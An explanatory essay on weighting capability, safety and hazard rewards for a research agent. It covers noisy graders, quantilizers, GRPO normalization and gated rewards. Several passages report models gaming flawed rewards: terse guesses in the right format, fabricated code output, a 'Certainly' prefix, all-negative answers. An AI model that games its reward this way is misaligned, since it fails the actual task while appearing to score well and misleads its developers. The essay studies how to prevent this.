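A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label that reads 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields 45 coins instead of 50.

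Discounting makes the forecast honest. In the example with 100 proposals, the winner's discounted total is 3.3, and its real total is also 3.3 on average, up from 3.0 with the original weights. But its true capability rises from 1.0 to 1.75, while its true safety falls from 1.0 to 0.6. Applying the same reliabilities to the five directions shows the effect more sharply:

| Direction | Equal weights | Discounted |
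|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | 4 | 5.6 |
| Interpretability tool | 9 | 3.8 |
| Oversight method | 5 | 3.8 |
| Red-teaming | 6 | 3.3 |
| Benchmark refresh | 3 | 1.3 |

The agent now chooses the training recipe, which has the lowest safety and the highest hazard of the five. Safety has lost influence only because it is harder to measure. For a single choice, this discounting is the right correction if the designer values the terms equally and the error estimates are right. It conflicts with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to weaken the incentive for capability when safety is hard to measure. The two fit different situations, because discounting assumes that the proposals already exist and the agent only has to pick one, whereas their model is about how a worker responds to the reward.

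The correction also requires numbers that designers rarely have. The 3-to-1 ratio depends on how noisy safety judgements are and on how much research directions actually differ in safety. If their true safety varied with a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the safety judgements would have a reliability of 0.8, and the ratio would be only about 1.15 to 1. The best correction also depends on whether the goal is to estimate the winner's value accurately or to choose the best option, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows for randomized experiments.

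During training, random errors largely average out over many proposals, so discounting the safety term for them would sacrifice safety for no reason. Designers who discount a training reward should therefore count only errors that recur for the same kind of proposal, as with the NanoChat change.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) accepts this kind of Bayesian correction as the obvious answer to noise, though often too hard to compute. The paper adds that a corrected estimate contains no more information than the original score. In the example, no other way of combining the same scores can beat 3.3 on average for a designer who values the terms equally, but better measurement can. Halving the error on safety, from 1.5 to 0.75, raises the real total to 3.5 even with the original equal weights, and raises true safety to 1.2 instead of lowering it.

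This is perhaps the clearest argument for putting measurement first, but it compares formulas only for a designer who has already decided how much each term is worth. Even with perfect scores, a designer who cares only about capability would choose the training recipe, while one who cares only about safety would choose the interpretability tool.

### Choosing at random from the top

Another approach is to search less hard. A *quantilizer* starts from a set of options that people consider reasonably safe, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top part, for example the top 10%. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as a compromise between imitating a person and maximizing a score. (MIRI is a research institute that studies AI risk.)

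The quantilizer's main attraction is a guarantee that holds wherever the scoring errors are. An agent that picks at random from the top 10% of options is at most ten times as likely to choose any given option as one that samples from the original distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times as high, as long as harm can't be negative. If 1% of the proposals that human researchers would make are dangerous, at most 10% of the quantilizer's choices will be, even if the grader gives every dangerous proposal the highest score. With the same grader, an agent that picked the best of 100 proposals would choose a dangerous one 63% of the time.

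The earlier example shows the downside of this caution. The table gives the winner's average real total, first with normal errors alone and then with 1% of proposals also overrated by 20 points.

| How the agent chooses | Normal errors only | With 1% overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Best of 100 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| At random from the top 10% | 2.1 | 1.9 |

If the errors are well behaved, the quantilizer achieves about 30% less than picking the best of 100. If a few errors are very large, it does better than either alternative. Picking the best of 10 has the same tenfold guarantee, since no option can be picked more often than it appears among the ten. A lab could therefore get much of the protection by generating fewer proposals.

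*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximized the reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. But only one quantilizer, which copied the top 1% of human attempts at making a one-legged robot hop, did substantially better than simply imitating human players. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

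Carey also shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how far the score can underrate an option. This condition fits a grader who overlooks dangers, but not one who also misses large benefits. If overrating is limited but underrating is not, either imitation or full maximization gives the better guarantee.

A quantilizer for research directions would need a safe starting distribution, and proposals by human researchers may not provide one. A quantilizer's guarantee, like a cap on each proposal, doesn't limit the accumulated risk of many choices, and Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Researchers also have little experience building them into training. One commenter on a newsletter by Forethought, a research organization, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

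### Testing the top-rated proposals

If a grader's mistakes do most harm where the agent is heading, developers can look for mistakes there. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* shows that the choice of test cases matters a great deal. The final improvement was 17.06 when the researchers tested the agent's highest-rated proposals, but 10.84 when they ran the same number of tests on randomly chosen ones.

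Random testing failed partly because it missed the overrated NanoChat change in the first round. The second round caught it after step 40, but the agent adjusted slowly, and the change still reached 80% of its NanoChat proposals at step 48 before declining. Random testing also produced a misleading success when a change to the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to one another, happened to improve one model by 1.43%. The predictor began to rate this change more highly, and by step 96 it appeared in 53% of the agent's proposals for unfamiliar models of the same family, where it made results worse on average. A real experiment measures one case accurately, but the predictor still has to generalize from it to other cases.

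Testing only the top-rated proposals corrects scores that are too high but rarely those that are too low. If a grader wrongly dismissed a whole approach to interpretability, the agent would stop proposing it, and no test would reveal the mistake. A developer can set aside part of the testing budget for low-rated proposals, but would then catch fewer of the errors that training is about to reinforce.

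The method also depends on getting a clear result soon. That was possible in this study because the models were small, and real runs took less than two hours on average. A safety project with a good benchmark could have a similar test, but an oversight method intended for much stronger models can't be tried on them until they exist. The hazard of publishing a list of attacks depends on who reads it and what they do with it, possibly years later. A grader's estimates of safety and hazard will therefore usually be checked against another judgement, by people with more time or expertise, and that judgement can also be wrong.

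## How far the choice depends on the weights

Suppose every score is accurate and a developer only has to set the weights in a weighted sum. The exact weights hardly matter if most reasonable choices lead to the same research direction, but they largely determine what the agent will work on if a small change leads to a different one.

### Switching weights

Leave hazard out for the moment, fix the weight on safety at 1 and call the weight on capability a. Two directions, A and B, tie when

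a × capability(A) + safety(A) = a × capability(B) + safety(B)

Solving for a gives the *switching weight*, the point where one overtakes the other:

a = (safety(B) − safety(A)) / (capability(A) − capability(B))

Red-teaming scores 2 points higher on capability than the interpretability tool and 1 point lower on safety, so they tie when the ratio of the capability weight to the safety weight is 0.5. The training recipe scores 5 points higher on capability than red-teaming and 6 points lower on safety, so they tie at a ratio of 1.2. The interpretability tool therefore scores highest below 0.5, red-teaming between 0.5 and 1.2, and the training recipe above 1.2.

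The hazard weight shifts these boundaries. With capability and safety both at a weight of 1 and hazard ignored, red-teaming beats the interpretability tool by 11 to 10. But red-teaming has 4 more points of hazard, so the two tie at a hazard weight of 0.25, and the interpretability tool wins at any higher weight. The table shows which capability weights select each direction, with the safety weight still at 1.

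| Hazard weight | Interpretability tool wins | Red-teaming wins | Training recipe wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.2 | above 1.2 |
| 0.25 | below 1.0 | 1.0 to 1.25 | above 1.25 |
| 0.5 | below 1.36 | never | above 1.36 |
| 1 | below 1.71 | never | above 1.71 |
| 2 | below 2.43 | never | above 2.43 |

Red-teaming can win only if the hazard weight is below about 0.39, so a developer who sets it at 0.4 instead of 0.3 rules out red-teaming, probably without meaning to. Caps on hazard have the same problem, since raising the cap from 5 to 6 changed the winner.

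A slightly wrong weight does little harm by the developer's own standards, because two directions score almost the same near a switching weight. If the right capability weight is 1.3 and the developer uses 1.1, the agent picks red-teaming over the training recipe. At the right weight, red-teaming is worth 12.2 and the training recipe 12.7. The harm is greater when people disagree about the weights. Someone who thinks the capability weight should be 0.5 values the interpretability tool at 9 and the training recipe at 5.5.

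### The weight a term really has

A term's influence depends on its scale as well as its weight in the formula. If a grader scored hazard from 0 to 100 and the other terms from 0 to 10, equal weights would make hazard count ten times as much. Designers can easily correct that, but differences in spread and correlations between terms are harder to notice.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work when rating staff. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two and the three are uncorrelated, the squared correlation with the total is 0.78 for publications and only 0.016 for each of the others. The dean can rescale the scores to give them the same spread. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66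 with the total, against 0.23 for publications, and a researcher could fairly complain that the dean counts teaching almost three times as much as research.

Paruolo and colleagues also examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. A component's influence was often very different from its stated importance, and in many cases correlations in the data meant that no set of non-negative weights could produce the intended balance.

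Psychologists have a measure for this, called the *effective weight*:

effective weight = covariance(total, weight × score) / variance(total)

The effective weights of all the terms add up to 100%. A negative one means that the total tends to fall as that term improves. For the five directions, with hazard reversed so that higher is better, they are:

| Weights on capability, safety and hazard | Capability | Safety | Hazard, reversed |
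|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| 1, 1, 1 | −35% | 108% | 27% |
| 2, 1, 1 | 139% | 5% | −44% |

With all three weights at 1, directions with more capability tend to score lower, because they also tend to be more hazardous and less safe, and the hazard and safety terms together outweigh the capability gain. Doubling the weight on capability reverses this, so more hazardous directions tend to score higher even though the formula still penalizes hazard.

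Research funding shows a similar pattern. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health score each application on five criteria, then judge an overall score separately instead of calculating it from the five. According to *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* (2016), scores for an applicant's approach varied most, with the middle half spanning 2.0 points, and correlated most strongly with the overall score, at 0.84. Scores for the research environment were mostly excellent, with the middle half spanning 1.0 point, and correlated least, at 0.44. *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)* (2024) found similar correlations, 0.78 for the research plan and 0.49 for the environment. These correlations don't prove that a wider spread of scores gives a criterion more influence, because reviewers may simply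 care more about the approach. But a criterion on which nearly everyone scores well can't do much to separate applicants, however important it is.

### How training changes the weights

Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, doubling every weight has no effect. If only one term varies within a group, its weight relative to the others has no effect either. Suppose the agent proposes five interpretability tools that all have a safety of 8 and a hazard of 1, with capabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The advantages run from −1.41 to +1.41 whether the capability weight is 1 or 0.01. A designer who adds capability as a minor tie-breaker therefore gives it full influence whenever the other terms tie.

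This division also hides how many terms a proposal does well on. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one answer fails both rewards and the other earns one, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer earns both, they are still −0.71 and +0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the examples above.)

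Their method, GDPO, calculates a separate advantage for each term before combining them, as Girgis and colleagues do. It then rescales the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger.

An answer that earns both rewards now has an advantage of 1.41 before the rescaling, twice that of an answer that earns one. A small model trained to use software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and its formatting was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division worked less well, because the model never learned the required format.

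Normalizing each term separately also changes the effective weights. Among the five directions, hazard has a standard deviation of 2.1 and capability 2.8, so dividing by these numbers raises hazard's weight relative to capability by about a third. With capability and safety weighted at 1, the interpretability tool overtakes red-teaming at a hazard weight of 0.17 instead of 0.25. With all weights at 1, the training recipe replaces the benchmark refresh in last place.

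Because the method divides by the spread of scores within each group, two proposals with hazards of 1 and 2 get the same hazard advantages as two proposals in another group with hazards of 1 and 10. This is worrying because the size of the difference is what a designer most wants a hazard score to show. It also means that trading 1 point of hazard for 1 point of capability has no fixed meaning, since the value of a point changes from group to group.

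*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows how normalization can magnify noise. In its example, a model has almost mastered one term, and its scores on four answers differ by only about 0.05 from their average. Normalization inflates these differences to 1.41, close to the 1.73 for a real difference on the other term, and the two best answers swap places. *SAW* instead weights each term by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a term loses influence as its scores become more uniform. The gains were small. In one tool-use comparison, accuracy rose from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO.

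### When the easy terms take over

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a designer can control priorities by changing a weight. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text). They kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong answers to hard competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. Staying within the limit was so much easier than answering correctly that the model learned to do it at most of the weights tested.

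Changing the formula worked better than adjusting the weights. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a short answer only if it was correct, the share of overlong answers changed steadily with the weight. With GDPO, this condition raised accuracy on the hard problems from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A hazard term could behave like the length term, because an agent can lower hazard just by proposing benchmark refreshes, while finding a direction that greatly improves safety is hard.

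The clearest example of fixed weights going wrong comes from Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (a different group from the one that developed PAPO). They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, on 10,000 math problems with three rewards:

- *Accuracy*: 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
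- *Format*: 1 if the reasoning and the answer are in the right places, and 0 otherwise.
- *Length*: 1 for up to 2,800 tokens, falling steadily to 0 at 3,000.

The table shows the average scores out of 100 on three sets of test problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
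| Weights adjusted during training | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

With equal weights, the model became much worse at math, and its accuracy on the hardest test fell from 26.0 to 6.8. A short, neatly formatted wrong answer received 2 of the 3 available points, and the model soon produced mostly such answers. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. When a group contains no correct answers, every answer in it gets the same accuracy score, so accuracy has no effective weight in that group, regardless of its nominal weight. Doubling accuracy's weight relative to the other two terms recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

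The successful method recalculates the weights at every step. It raises a term's weight if the term's average score is below the others', if its scores vary a lot relative to that average, or if it has stopped improving. Simpler rules did less well. Accuracy was 51.2 when the fastest-improving terms got more weight and 43.5 when the lowest-scoring terms did. Yuan and colleagues also tried starting from the weights that favored accuracy. Accuracy was 57.4 when these weights served only as a starting point and 60.2 when they continued to influence the adjustments.

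Switching weights show how much someone must value accuracy to prefer each model. If format and length each have a weight of 1, accuracy needs a weight above 2.1 for the model with adjusted weights to beat the one with equal weights, and above 5.8 for the untrained model to beat it. Equal weights therefore produced the better model by the designers' formula. Most people would still call that model a failure because a tidy wrong answer is nearly useless, and a gate is a more direct way to express that view than any weight.

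Adjusting the weights undermines one reason to use a weighted sum, which is that it makes the trade-offs explicit. If a research agent's capability scores stopped improving, this method would give capability more weight relative to safety and hazard, even though nobody had decided that it should count for more.

The damage from equal weights also depended on the training setup. The same rewards and weights gave an accuracy of 52.5 with GDPO and 54.3 with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second model to predict the reward instead of comparing answers within a group. For another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights under GRPO raised accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9, and adjusted weights raised it to 18.6. Most of these results come from single training runs, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. Accuracy also ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 as Yuan and colleagues varied the adjustment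 method's own settings. At the low end, the trained model was slightly less accurate than the untrained one.

Sometimes the weights hardly matter. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues rewarded helpfulness, correctness and coherence, three highly correlated scores. Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct raised their average from 57.9 to between 78.7 and 79.5 under every weighting method. Lu and colleagues found little difference even with terms as distinct as accuracy, brevity and clarity. Accuracy averaged 83.2% when it had half of the weight and 83.7% when it had a quarter.

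### Why crude weights often work

Psychologists had already found that exact weights can matter surprisingly little. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared ways of combining test scores and other information to predict an outcome. Fitted weights came from a statistical analysis of past cases, while random weights had the right sign but an arbitrary size. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the real outcome.

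| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of psychology students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time and beat the fitted weights for both groups of students. Fitted weights pick up accidents of the sample, especially a small one, and there were only 90 students in Illinois and 111 in Oregon. Fitted weights did better than equal weights for the diagnoses, where the sample had 861 patients. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) proved that equal weights can replace fitted ones under very general conditions with almost no loss of accuracy.

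Dawes also recommended equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome, because there is then no data to fit the weights to. His example was choosing graduate students for their eventual professional success, which might take 20 years to judge. Choosing research directions often presents the same problem, because nobody has a record of how much past proposals reduced the risk from AI.

The result depends on several conditions. Each score must point in the right direction, and all the scores must have the same spread. The scores also mustn't be negatively correlated with one another. To see why, take two scores, X and Y, with equal spreads and a correlation of r. One person gives X twice the weight of Y, and another does the opposite. The correlation between their totals is

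agreement = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

| Correlation between X and Y | Agreement between the totals |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −0.9 | −0.36 |

Different weights give almost identical totals when the two scores rise and fall together. If the scores conflict strongly, someone who doubles the weight on one tends to favor the directions that someone who doubles the weight on the other would reject. Among the five directions, capability and low hazard have a correlation of −0.89. Whether Dawes's result applies to research proposals therefore depends largely on whether the proposals that score highest on capability are also the most dangerous.

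### Choosing among the best options

McClelland (1978) pointed out in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* that people usually narrow their options to the Pareto front before choosing. On the Pareto front, an option can be better in one respect only by being worse in another. Scores that rise together across all the options can therefore conflict among the best ones. In the running example, removing the benchmark refresh changes the correlation between capability and safety from −0.57 to −0.97.

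*Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making* (Stillwell and Edwards, 1979) shows the same effect in a simulation with 1,000 options and five attributes. Totals with equal weights had a correlation of 0.75 with totals using the correct weights across all the options, but only 0.51 among the 100 options on the Pareto front.

Training may make a research agent's choice depend more on the weights. Early on, its proposals could range from poor on every term to good on every term, much like grant applications, whose criterion scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 in the National Institutes of Health study. As the agent stops making poor proposals, more of the remaining differences are likely to be trade-offs between terms. Weights that seemed unimportant in a short test could then determine which proposal it chooses.

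McClelland's best example is one that Dawes used a year later to support equal weights. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker, but opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman had experts rate 80 bullets, then weighted the goals equally because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights. The city adopted the bullet they selected this way, which stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people seriously.

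Dawes notes that only eight of the 80 bullets were on the Pareto front. McClelland shows that only three of those could win under any weights. The other five, like the oversight method, are on the front but can never win. If the weights on stopping power and low injury add up to 1, the least harmful of the three wins when stopping power has a weight below 0.33, a compromise wins from 0.33 to 0.54, and the bullet with the most stopping power wins above 0.54. Equal weights put stopping power at 0.5, only 0.04 below the point where the winner changes. With a weight of 0.7 on stopping power, the compromise scores 0.45 and the most powerful bullet 0.70.

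Equal weights still led to a better bullet than the old one. They are a reasonable way to avoid bad options but are much less reliable for choosing among good ones.

McClelland, like Stillwell and Edwards, suggests a middle course of agreeing only on the order of importance. In the simulation, totals calculated from weights in the correct order but of the wrong sizes had a correlation of 0.96 with the correct totals, even on the Pareto front. McClelland also describes a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, using an automobile club's weights as the standard. Equal weighting led to a car worth 59 points, when the best was worth 68. Weighting based only on the order of importance led to the best car.

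For the three terms, such weights could be 3, 2 and 1, from most to least important. Of the six possible orders, the training recipe wins in the two that put capability first, and the interpretability tool wins in the other four. With these weights, people who agree on whether capability comes first would choose the same direction, even if they disagree about the rest of the order.

Agreeing on the order may be difficult. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* describes a system for scoring health research questions that lets outside groups set the weights. Funders tend to favor reducing disease, programme managers care more about whether a treatment can be delivered, and the public often puts fairness and ethics first. *Setting weights for fifteen CHNRI criteria at the global and regional level* (Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 75% of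 the exercises using this system did not involve these groups.

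## Whether exploitation needs a faulty measure

People can agree on the weights and still get an agent that neglects what they care about most. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that training exploits whichever term the graders measure worst, raising the total reward without a matching gain in what the designers want. This happened when a frozen predictor kept overrating the same change to NanoChat. If this explanation is right, better graders would prevent exploitation.

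The other explanation is that adding the terms together can lead to exploitation even if every score is correct, because training favors the points that are easiest to earn. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model with equal weights, and it learned to give short, tidy, wrong answers. They point out that a sum doesn't show where its points came from. A correct answer in the wrong format can earn the same total as a wrong answer in the right format, and training then treats them as equally good.

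### An easy reward and a hard one

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove a version of the second explanation. Their model has a primary reward, such as one for a correct answer, and a secondary reward, such as one for a short answer. An agent either earns a reward or doesn't, and it chooses among three options:

- The *easy option* always earns the secondary reward, and also earns the primary reward with probability η (eta).
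- The *hard option* earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ (rho), and nothing if it fails.
- The *null option* never earns anything.

A high η means that the two rewards go well together, and a high ρ means that serious attempts at the primary reward usually succeed.

A rule for combining the rewards is symmetric if it pays the same for either reward alone. An equal sum is one example. Under any such rule, both options earn the payment for both rewards with probability η. The rest of the time, the easy option is certain to earn the payment for one reward, while the hard option earns it only with probability ρ. The easy option's average lead is therefore

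lead = (1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (payment for one reward − payment for none)

This is positive whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates then push the probability of the easy option towards 100% from any starting point. Their proof requires that the rule give a higher score for one reward than for none, and at least as high a score for both as for one.

An agent can come to favor the easy option even when its average reward is only slightly higher. With ρ at 0.9 and η at 0.1, an equally weighted sum gives the easy option an average reward of 1.10 and the hard option 1.01. In one calculation, the agent starts by choosing the hard option 45% of the time and the easy one 5%. It chooses the hard option more often at first, but after about 10,000 updates it chooses the easy one 99% of the time.

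Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wants. If the primary reward is really worth P and the secondary reward S, switching from the hard option to the easy one costs

loss = (1 − η) × (ρ × P − S)

A designer who values the two rewards equally loses nothing, because the easy option delivers more. The loss is positive only if ρ × P is greater than S. Someone who blames faulty measures can therefore reply that the theorem is about a designer who had accurate scores but used a formula that misstated their priorities.

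### Short answers and negative answers

The experiments are harder to explain away. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on difficult math problems. The primary reward was for a correct answer. In one test, the secondary reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens. In the other, it was for giving a negative final answer, although only about 5% of correct answers were negative.

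A developer might want brevity, and counting tokens measures it perfectly. The negative-answer reward simulates a flaw in a grader, since developers don't want more negative answers. The table gives pass@4, the share of new problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Reward in training | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
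| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Secondary reward only if correct | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

When a reward for brevity was added with equal weight, the 4B model's average answer shrank from 310 tokens to 9, just enough for a guess in the required format. With the reward for negative answers, almost all of its answers became negative.

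A weight of 0.9 on correctness kept the 4B model from collapsing in the negative-answer test, but the 1.7B model still gave negative answers 99.9% of the time. Li and colleagues tried secondary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but none prevented it. In the brevity test, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 failed on both models.

Scoring the finished models with the formulas shows whether the formula or the training caused the problem. The next table gives these scores for the 4B model and brevity, using the share of single attempts that were correct or short.

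| Reward in training | Correct | Short | Total at 0.5 and 0.5 | Total at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Equal sum | 20.7% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Secondary reward only if correct | 43.8% | 70.5% | 0.57 | 0.46 |

With equal weights, training produced the model with the highest total, which is the one that guesses, so a developer who dislikes that model should change the formula. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, training failed to maximize the formula. The resulting model scores 0.28, while a model trained without any reward for brevity scores 0.47 on the same formula. Neither a wrong measurement nor a misstated priority explains that gap.

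### How a small weight can stop mattering

This happens partly because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which cancels a term's weight when no other term varies within the group. If every answer to a hard problem is wrong, brevity has its full effect, however small its weight. Groups with no correct answer are common early in training on hard problems. The untrained 1.7B model failed all four attempts on 86% of the test problems.

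The division can mislead training even when the agent sometimes succeeds. Suppose a designer gives 5 points for a safety score of 7 or more and 1 point for a hazard score of 1 or less. A benchmark refresh always earns the hazard point. The agent's red-teaming proposals never earn that point, and only 30% of them reach a safety score of 7, but they still average 1.5 points, so red-teaming is the better choice under the designer's formula.

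Now suppose the agent proposes seven benchmark refreshes and one red-teaming project. The red-teaming proposal gets an advantage of +2.65 if it succeeds and −2.65 if it fails. Since it fails 70% of the time, its average advantage is −1.06, and training makes red-teaming rarer. A safety reward of 500 points instead of 5 would not change these advantages, because a single reward that differs from seven identical ones is always the same distance from the mean after dividing by the standard deviation.

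The option an agent settles on therefore depends on where it starts. For the same success rate and ratio of weights, Li and colleagues calculate that an agent settles on the hard option if it starts by choosing it 85% of the time. If it starts by choosing the hard option 10% of the time and the easy option 60%, it settles on the easy one. Without the division, the average updates would lead to the hard option from both starting points. But removing the division doesn't help if the weights are equal. Under those conditions, the 4B model still collapsed to a pass@4 of 0.212 with brevity.

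Calculating a separate advantage for each reward didn't help either (pass@4 was 0.217), although this method had worked well for Liu and colleagues and for Girgis and colleagues. A weak penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the collapse, and a strong one prevented almost all learning.

### Limits and gates

Li and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier, which lowers the secondary reward's weight once the model earns that reward often enough, but it did not stop the model from guessing. They set the target at half of all answers. When the share of short answers passed 50%, the multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, and from then on the reward was for correctness alone. The model kept guessing because by then it hardly ever produced the longer reasoning that the correctness reward could have reinforced.

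The experiment is limited evidence against a limit on hazard, because its constraint required more of a secondary property, whereas a hazard limit restricts harm. Still, an agent could meet a limit on average hazard by proposing benchmark refreshes, then get stuck proposing them in the same way after the penalty is gone.

A gate worked much better. Li and colleagues pay for the secondary reward only when the agent has earned the primary one:

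reward = primary × (1 + λ × secondary) / (1 + λ)

Here λ sets the size of the bonus and isn't a Lagrange multiplier. With λ at 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. A failed attempt at the hard option now earns no less than a shortcut that satisfies only the secondary reward. In the two-reward model, GRPO's average updates then lead to the hard option from any starting point, as long as serious attempts sometimes succeed and η is below 1.

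In the brevity test, the 4B model's answers were 44% shorter when trained with the gate than when trained on correctness alone, while pass@4 fell only from 0.634 to 0.581. The size of the bonus had little effect on the 1.7B model's accuracy, which stayed between 25.4% and 28.2% as λ went from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone.

The gate needs to give some reward for long correct answers. When Li and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, the 4B model again learned to guess, and its pass@4 was 0.219. It even produced a smaller share of correct, short answers than the gated model did (20.5% compared with 33.2%).

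The results were less uniform on other models. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with equal weights kept up with correctness-only training for most of the negative-answer test before its accuracy collapsed to 4.4%, so a short trial would have missed the problem. In the brevity test, the same model collapsed early, partly recovered and finished at 57.9%, against 70.8% for correctness alone. Two Llama models could often reason within a 128-token limit. On those models, the gate reached 65.7% and 62.7% accuracy, but the Lagrange multiplier also stayed above 60%, so the gate had no large advantage.

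### When the grader is wrong

The evidence for the first explanation also needs refining, because training doesn't always exploit the worst-measured term. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where a program can check every answer, and deliberately added mistakes to the grader. When the mistakes were random, the models learned more slowly but usually reached a similar final performance.

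A simple formula helps explain this. If a grader accepts or rejects each answer, the strength of the learning signal is proportional to

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

A grader that makes each kind of mistake 20% of the time has a J of 0.6, so the model still learns in the right direction. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns the wrong thing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, a model trained with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions scored 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% when trained without errors. But a Llama model in the same study collapsed with only 30% flipped, so J isn't a reliable guide to how much noise a particular model can tolerate.

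Mistakes that follow a pattern are much more dangerous. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code, invent its output and give that as the answer. Accuracy at the end of training was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the grader accepted the word "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

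Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of answers that contain the pattern. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the rest of their group. They tested many three-token patterns and found three main outcomes:

- Frequent patterns that went with bad answers caused collapse.
- Rare patterns that went with bad answers usually faded away before doing harm.
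- Patterns that went with good answers tended to spread, and learning stalled once nearly every answer got full marks.

The grader's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In one test, the grader accepted answers close enough to the right one, whether above or below it. When it accepted near misses on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start but the result was worse, because training pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

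Even a very inaccurate grader can do limited damage if it errs by being too strict. When the grader rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and another inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, though later than usual. Wrongly rejecting safe proposals under a hazard term may likewise slow training rather than ruin it, unless the grader rejects a whole field and leaves the agent no acceptable way to propose work in it.

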